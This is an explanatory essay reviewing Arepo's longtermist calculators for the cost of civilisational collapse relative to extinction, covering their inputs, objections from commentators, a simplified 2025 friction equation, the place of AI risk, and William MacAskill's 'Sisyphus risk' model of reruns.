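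In the second version, Arepo assumes that war speeds up technology, especially the dangerous kind. Arepo halves the length of the curves for extinction and collapse, shortens the multiplanetary curve by a quarter, and then takes a fifth of the resulting loss, assuming the effect would last about thirty years of a 150-year time of perils. The faster development of dangerous technology does less harm than the lost progress on Arepo's pessimistic inputs, but six times more on Denkenberger's. Arepo isn't sure whether the two effects are alternatives or should be added together, so the estimate for a single war could vary severalfold even among people who agree on all other inputs.

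To model averting Covid, Arepo moves us forward one progress year and shortens the technology curves by 0.5%. The spreadsheet also applies this speed-up to every later civilisation, and so shortens the time preindustrial survivors need to regain industry. Part of the estimated benefit of averting Covid is therefore that people rebuilding after a collapse, perhaps thousands of years from now, would progress slightly faster. It is hard to see how a pandemic in 2020 could slow them down.

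The estimate for saving a life assumes that everyone contributes equally to the pace of technology. With a population of 7.888 billion, Arepo shortens the curves for our time of perils by one part in 7.888 billion, then takes a fifth of the gain, because a saved life adds about thirty years out of the same 150 years. With the pessimistic inputs, about 210 billion saved lives would do as much for the long-run future as preventing extinction. The comparison counts only the effect on humanity's chance of reaching the stars, not the value of the lives themselves.

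### What the program can't yet do

A run can take several minutes or longer on Arepo's 2019 laptop, mostly because a civilisation in any progress year can fall back to any earlier year. Doubling the number of progress years therefore roughly quadruples the computation. An early test with 1,000 progress years took 153 seconds, and Arepo guessed that 10,000 would take most of a day. To limit the run time, the pessimistic runs stop at 3,000 progress years, ten civilisations and twenty settlements. The limit on civilisations makes little difference in those runs, because the success probability falls to about 1% by the fourth reboot. It could matter more for someone who expects later civilisations to do well.

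The long run time also makes a Monte Carlo simulation impractical. This would run the model many times with randomly varied inputs to show how widely the answers spread. Arepo's spreadsheet changes one danger at a time and keeps the other inputs fixed, so it can't show how errors in several inputs would combine. Arepo also lists the program's minimal automated testing as a limitation.

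## What are the main objections, and how do simpler models compare?

The most obvious objection to both calculators is that every input is a guess. Arepo agrees, and asks nobody to take any single output very seriously. The defence is that longtermists are guessing already. A funder who spends only on preventing extinction is tacitly assuming that

extinction risk removed per dollar > collapse risk removed per dollar × proportionate cost of a collapse

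The last term in the simple calculator ranged from 0.02 to 0.96 across the six sets of inputs. At 0.02, the funder is right unless preventing collapse costs less than a fiftieth as much as preventing extinction, but at 0.96 the funder is wrong if both cost the same to prevent.

This is a good reply to someone who would rather do without numbers, but a weaker defence of these particular models. The funder needs only a rough idea of one ratio, and guessing 65 inputs may not estimate it better than guessing it directly. Breaking an estimate into parts helps when we know more about the parts than about the whole, which is truer of the chance of regaining industry than of what would follow. Arepo also isn't sure how many funders make the assumption. Open Philanthropy and Founders Pledge, which both support longtermist work, had budgets covering global catastrophes of all sizes, though perhaps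 not for longtermist reasons.

### Is collapse too unlikely to matter?

Vasco Grilo, whose inputs gave the 0.02, thinks the dangers themselves are tiny. Leaving aside AI powerful enough to transform the world, Grilo puts the annual risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion. Grilo also thinks even extinction might not be final, because another intelligent species could evolve. After a catastrophe like the one that killed the dinosaurs, Grilo expects this to take 132 million years on average, and assumes the Earth will stay habitable for a billion years. The chance that no such species evolves in that time is then e^(−1000/132), or about 0.05%.

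Arepo suspects that the Earth will support intelligent life for only another 100 to 500 million years. Putting those figures into Grilo's formula raises the chance of failure to between 2% and 47%. Human intelligence may also have been an evolutionary accident. A new intelligent species would find the fissile material gone and the phosphorus spread thinly over the seabed.

Arepo's main reply is that a collapse could do lasting harm even without causing extinction. It could leave people without industry for thousands of years, exposed to natural disasters and disease. It could also leave their descendants so short of resources that they spend centuries or millennia with dangerous biotechnology before they can return to the Moon.

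Grilo replied that a large enough collapse is also very unlikely, and estimated the chance that the climatic effects of nuclear war kill half the world's population before 2050 at about 3 in a million. If that is right, the harm from a collapse hardly matters. Arepo accepted that the calculators might not suit someone with Grilo's views.

But such low figures require extraordinary confidence in the reasoning behind them. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that nuclear war carries an annual extinction risk of 1 in 10,000. That possibility alone adds 1 in 10 billion to their overall estimate, about seventeen times Grilo's figure.

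### Worse futures

David Denkenberger stopped modelling recovery explicitly in his own work on nuclear war because he saw other ways a catastrophe could do lasting harm. It could make global totalitarianism more likely, or result in AI with worse values. He switched to estimating the loss of long-term value directly.

Arepo deliberately left values out of the model, seeing no predictable pattern in how they would change from one civilisation to the next. Users who expect a difference can separate the chance of success without a collapse from the chance of success after one, and value success after a collapse differently. In Arepo's example for the simple calculator, 0.38 of the 0.52 success probability comes from reaching the stars without a serious setback, and the other 0.14 from later attempts. If the futures built by later civilisations were worth half as much, the loss from a preindustrial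 collapse would rise from 0.56 to 0.74.

Denkenberger's point matters most to people who are optimistic about recovery. Someone might think a collapse unlikely and feel certain that any survivors would reach the stars, but value the survivors' future 10% less than ours. For that person, a collapse would be about a tenth as bad as extinction, but the calculators would give a loss of zero.

### The 2025 equation

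Arepo came to think that the sequence had probably gone too far towards complexity, and in the October 2025 essay replaced the Markov chain with one equation. Let *r* be the annual risk of collapse and *N* the number of years a civilisation like ours needs to get from the start of its time of perils to the stars. We have been through 80 of those years, so

our chance of success = (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 80)

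Each collapse multiplies the years the next civilisation needs by the friction, *f*. The *k*th civilisation, counting ours as the first, therefore has

chance of success = (1 − *r*)^(*N* × *f*^(*k* − 1))

Suppose the annual risk is 0.1% and we need 120 years in total, of which 40 remain. Our chance of success is then 0.999^40 = 96%. At a friction of 16, the next civilisation needs 16 × 120 = 1,920 years, so its chance of success is 0.999^1,920 = 15%. A collapse therefore reduces the chance of success by a fraction of 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.96, or about 0.85.

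Only part of that loss comes from friction. Even with a friction of 1, which makes progress as easy the second time, the next civilisation's chance is 89%, below our 96%, because it has to start from year zero. A collapse adds 80 + *N*(*f* − 1) years of exposure, and the 80 doesn't depend on friction. The table shows the resulting losses for *N* = 120.

| Annual risk of collapse | Friction 1 | Friction 1.4 | Friction 4 | Friction 16 |
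|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| 0.3% | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.73 | nearly 1 |
| 1.6% | 0.72 | 0.88 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |

At the highest annual risk, having to repeat the last 80 years makes a collapse 72% as bad as extinction, even with no shortage of resources.

Arepo offers these inputs only as illustrations. The 120 years is double Elon Musk's estimate of how long it would take to develop a Mars colony, and an alternative, 155 years, comes from a Metaculus forecast about a self-sustaining colony there by 2100. Neither is an estimate for reaching another star. A third figure, 360 years, is based on the two most cautious answers in a poll of five effective altruists.

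The two lower risks come from adding up published estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The 1.6% is based on three near misses. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. In the same crisis, a Soviet submarine needed the consent of three officers to launch a nuclear weapon, and one refused. Later, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov declined to report an apparent American attack. Arepo puts our chances of escaping war on these occasions at 2/3, 19/27 and 3/4, which multiply to 35%. Over 80 years, that implies a risk of 1.3% a year, which Arepo raises to 1.6% for other near misses and other dangers. The 1.6% is probably too high as a risk of collapse, because it is mostly the risk of some nuclear war, and a limited one need not bring down civilisation.

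The equation also omits two things that the calculators include: the chance that survivors never regain modern technology, which would make a collapse worse, and any attempts after the next one, which would make it less bad. With a 0.3% risk and a friction of 1.4, and assuming that every collapse leads to a reboot, the next civilisation has a 60% chance of succeeding directly, but there is about a 92% chance that it or one of its successors will succeed. Counting later attempts for both our civilisation and the next reduces the loss from a collapse from 0.32 to about 0.07. At a friction of 16, later attempts make almost no difference, because the third civilisation would need 30,000 years.

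Arepo slightly exaggerates how fast mild friction builds up. At a friction of 1.4, Arepo treats the fourth civilisation as equivalent to the second at a friction of 4, and the fifth as equivalent to the second at 16. By the essay's own equation, these should be the fifth and ninth civilisations, not the fourth and fifth.

### Would later civilisations be slower?

The case for friction is that each civilisation leaves fewer accessible resources for the next. Arepo compares civilisation to people who live off a very tall apple tree, picking the lowest fruit first and building longer ladders as they go. If they fall and lose their ladders, they have to start again with only the high fruit left. Fossil fuels and fissile material are gone once used. Phosphorus and copper still exist after use, but we scatter them, and gathering them again takes energy. If scarcity slows a later civilisation's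 progress, that civilisation spends more years consuming heavily and leaves even less for the one after it.

Luisa Rodriguez and the researcher Carl Shulman have suggested informally that later civilisations might develop as easily as we did, or more easily, because of what we would leave behind. Arepo replies that scrap is a one-off windfall and most of it wouldn't last. Much refined metal might corrode away within about 500 years. Recycling also loses metal. At 5% per round and one round a decade, about half would be gone after 130 years. Collecting scrap over hundreds of miles might also cost more than mining a single rich deposit.

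Who is right depends a lot on the kind of collapse. In the full calculator's pessimistic scenario, a fall to preindustrial technology takes about 11,000 years to reverse, by which time little scrap would be usable. But a fall to industrial technology is much more likely in that scenario, and those survivors could start using the scrap at once. Corrosion is also a smaller problem for iron than for rarer metals, because iron ore is itself mostly iron oxide. Arepo roughly estimated in 2022 that phosphorus reserves might last for between 2 and 14 civilisations, though the poorer deposits could be hard for a recovering society to exploit.

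Arepo conceded in the notes to the calculators that the first reboot or two, which would also have old machines to study, might have slightly better prospects than ours once they reached the time of perils. The machines are unlikely to keep working, though. When a reader suggested leaving wind turbines and solar panels for the next civilisation, Arepo answered that without constant maintenance they would probably stop being useful within a couple of generations.

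Michael Dickens, who had commented on drafts of the sequence, accepted that depletion probably outweighs the scrap but questioned what it would slow down. He pointed out that in the parable, the hard part is rebuilding the ladders, and people who have rebuilt them are fine. The parable is therefore about recovery, whereas Arepo wanted to show that reaching the stars would be harder even after recovery. Arepo called this a good point and said a second version of the essay might fix it.

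Coal matters most to a society that is trying to industrialise, yet a friction of 16 means that a civilisation with nuclear weapons, and presumably with reactors and solar panels, would need 1,920 years to make the progress we could make in 120. Arepo bases the friction figures loosely on how much energy different sources return per unit of energy invested. In the notes to the full calculator, Arepo cites a return of about 30 for fossil fuels and 4 to 7 for solar panels, but also mentions a paper that finds higher returns for renewables. Even without that paper's higher returns, the ratio of fossil to solar is only about 4 to 8, so Arepo has to add other shortages, a damaged climate or widespread disease to reach 16.

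Friction also matters only if danger builds up with time. The equation gives a slow civilisation the same annual risk as a fast one, for many more years. If the danger came from each new step in technology, a slower civilisation would face the same total risk over a longer period, and its chance of success would be 89% at any friction. Risk probably depends on both time and new technology, since existing weapons remain dangerous for as long as people keep them. Another commenter, Charlie Guthmann, suggested that a society with fewer resources might have to become more sustainable and so less prone to collapse. Arepo thought it was probably fine to treat annual risk and friction as independent as a starting point.

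### Where AI fits

Neither calculator has separate states for AI, which Arepo lists as a limitation. Nuclear weapons can threaten one civilisation after another in much the same way. Arepo expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to lead quickly to extinction, to lasting safety, or to a world much like ours with a powerful new tool. The first two would happen soon after its invention or not at all, so a steady annual risk describes them badly. Arepo hoped to divide all the states into those before AGI and those after it, and meanwhile suggested some workarounds for the full calculator:

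- Raise the risk of extinction in the middle and later part of our own time of perils only.
- Raise it at the start of the multiplanetary state, or edit the code so that this applies only to our civilisation.
- Run the program with and without an increased risk of extinction, and attribute a suitable share of the difference to AI.

Someone who thinks AI will decide everything can also set the chance of becoming multiplanetary to zero and allow a direct move from the time of perils to lasting safety.

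These changes let a user include danger from AI, but they don't show whether preventing an AI disaster is worth more than preventing a nuclear war. Dickens doubted that other catastrophes could matter as much as AI and asked for explicit modelling. Arepo listed ten things such a comparison would need and admitted that the earlier model covered little beyond the first three: the annual risk of other catastrophes, the difficulty of recovering from them, and the difficulty of succeeding after that. The other seven included whether safe AI would prevent later wars, and whether one success with AI would make another likely after a collapse.

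Arepo roughly compared the threat from other catastrophes with that from AI, assuming that the other catastrophes have an annual risk of 1–2%, or 20–35% over 10 to 20 years. If a collapse lowers the chance of success by at least 10%, they are a bigger threat than AI on the more conservative estimates of AI risk, but a smaller one on the most pessimistic. The 20–35% range is a little high. At 1% a year, the risk over ten years is just under 10%, so with a 10% reduction in the chance of success, the expected loss could be as low as 1% of the future.

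Arepo says in the essay that the argument is irrelevant if AGI will arrive in not much more than a decade, will drive us extinct if it goes wrong, and will solve all our other problems if it goes well. Forecasts have moved sharply towards the first of these conditions. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also finds many sceptics. An early arrival wouldn't settle the other two conditions. Arepo points out that AI might cause a collapse without killing everyone, for instance by triggering a nuclear launch, or might speed up ordinary life with many of the same dangers.

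Even if all three conditions hold, a collapse before AGI arrives would still be very bad, but there would be little time for one to happen. Over ten years, an annual risk of 0.1% adds up to 1%, which is small beside most longtermists' estimates of the danger from AI, though an annual risk of 1.6% adds up to a more comparable 15%. If AGI is two years away, even the higher rate gives only 3%.

### MacAskill's reruns

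William MacAskill published a separate model in December 2025 that drops the third condition. He thinks several countries or companies might control superintelligent AI for decades without making the world safe from pandemics and war. A catastrophe in that period could set technology back by a century or more, and people would have to develop advanced AI again and face the same dangers. He calls the extra risk "Sisyphus risk".

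Let *p* be the chance of an existential catastrophe on the way to lasting safety, and *q* the chance that a civilisation that avoids one later suffers such a setback. If there can be only one setback, and the second run is as dangerous as the first,

total risk = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *p*

MacAskill takes *p* = 17% from Toby Ord's estimate for this century and supposes that *q* is 10%. The total is 18.4%, so the possibility of a setback adds 1.4 percentage points. If setbacks can happen repeatedly, the total risk *E* satisfies *E* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*qE*, which gives

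*E* = *p* ÷ (1 − (1 − *p*)*q*)

With the same numbers this is 18.5%, hardly any higher, because few civilisations would suffer two setbacks.

In MacAskill's model, a setback after superintelligence makes a civilisation that has already come through the dangers go through them again, which multiplies its chance of success by 1 − *p*. On Arepo's scale, the proportionate loss is therefore exactly *p*, or 0.17, compared with 0.56 for a preindustrial collapse in Arepo's example for the simple calculator and 0.44 in the full calculator's pessimistic scenario. This loss is lower because MacAskill assumes that survivors always recover and face the same odds as before, with no friction. On those assumptions, a setback before superintelligence would not change the chance of success, since the survivors would only be starting the first run again.

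In the comments, Arepo said that the simple calculator covers MacAskill's concerns pretty well if the user reads "multiplanetary" as "post-AGI". With that change, the calculator gives the same total risk of 18.5% when either time of perils has a 17% chance of leading to extinction and an 83% chance of leading to the post-AGI state, and the post-AGI state has a 10% chance of falling back to future perils.

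MacAskill expects reruns to be more dangerous than the first run, because he thinks society is on track to handle AI unusually well. If the risk from AI is 5% now and 20% in a rerun, a 10% chance of a setback adds about 2 percentage points, or 40% of the original risk. He also doubts that knowledge of how to make AI safe would survive a collapse, since most of it is in digital files, which decay without power and maintenance, or in the heads of a few researchers. Some commenters were more hopeful, because digital files are easy to copy and the most important ideas might fit into a short book.

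Another commenter asked what kind of uncertainty *p* represents. If making AI safe is like tossing a fair coin, each rerun is a new toss. But it might be like tossing a coin with either two heads or two tails, and we don't know which. Surviving once would then show that the problem is solvable with methods like ours, and a rerun would carry little risk from AI. MacAskill agreed that this lowers the rerun risk from AI, but thought engineered pandemics were closer to the fair coin, which makes them a larger share of the risk in any rerun.
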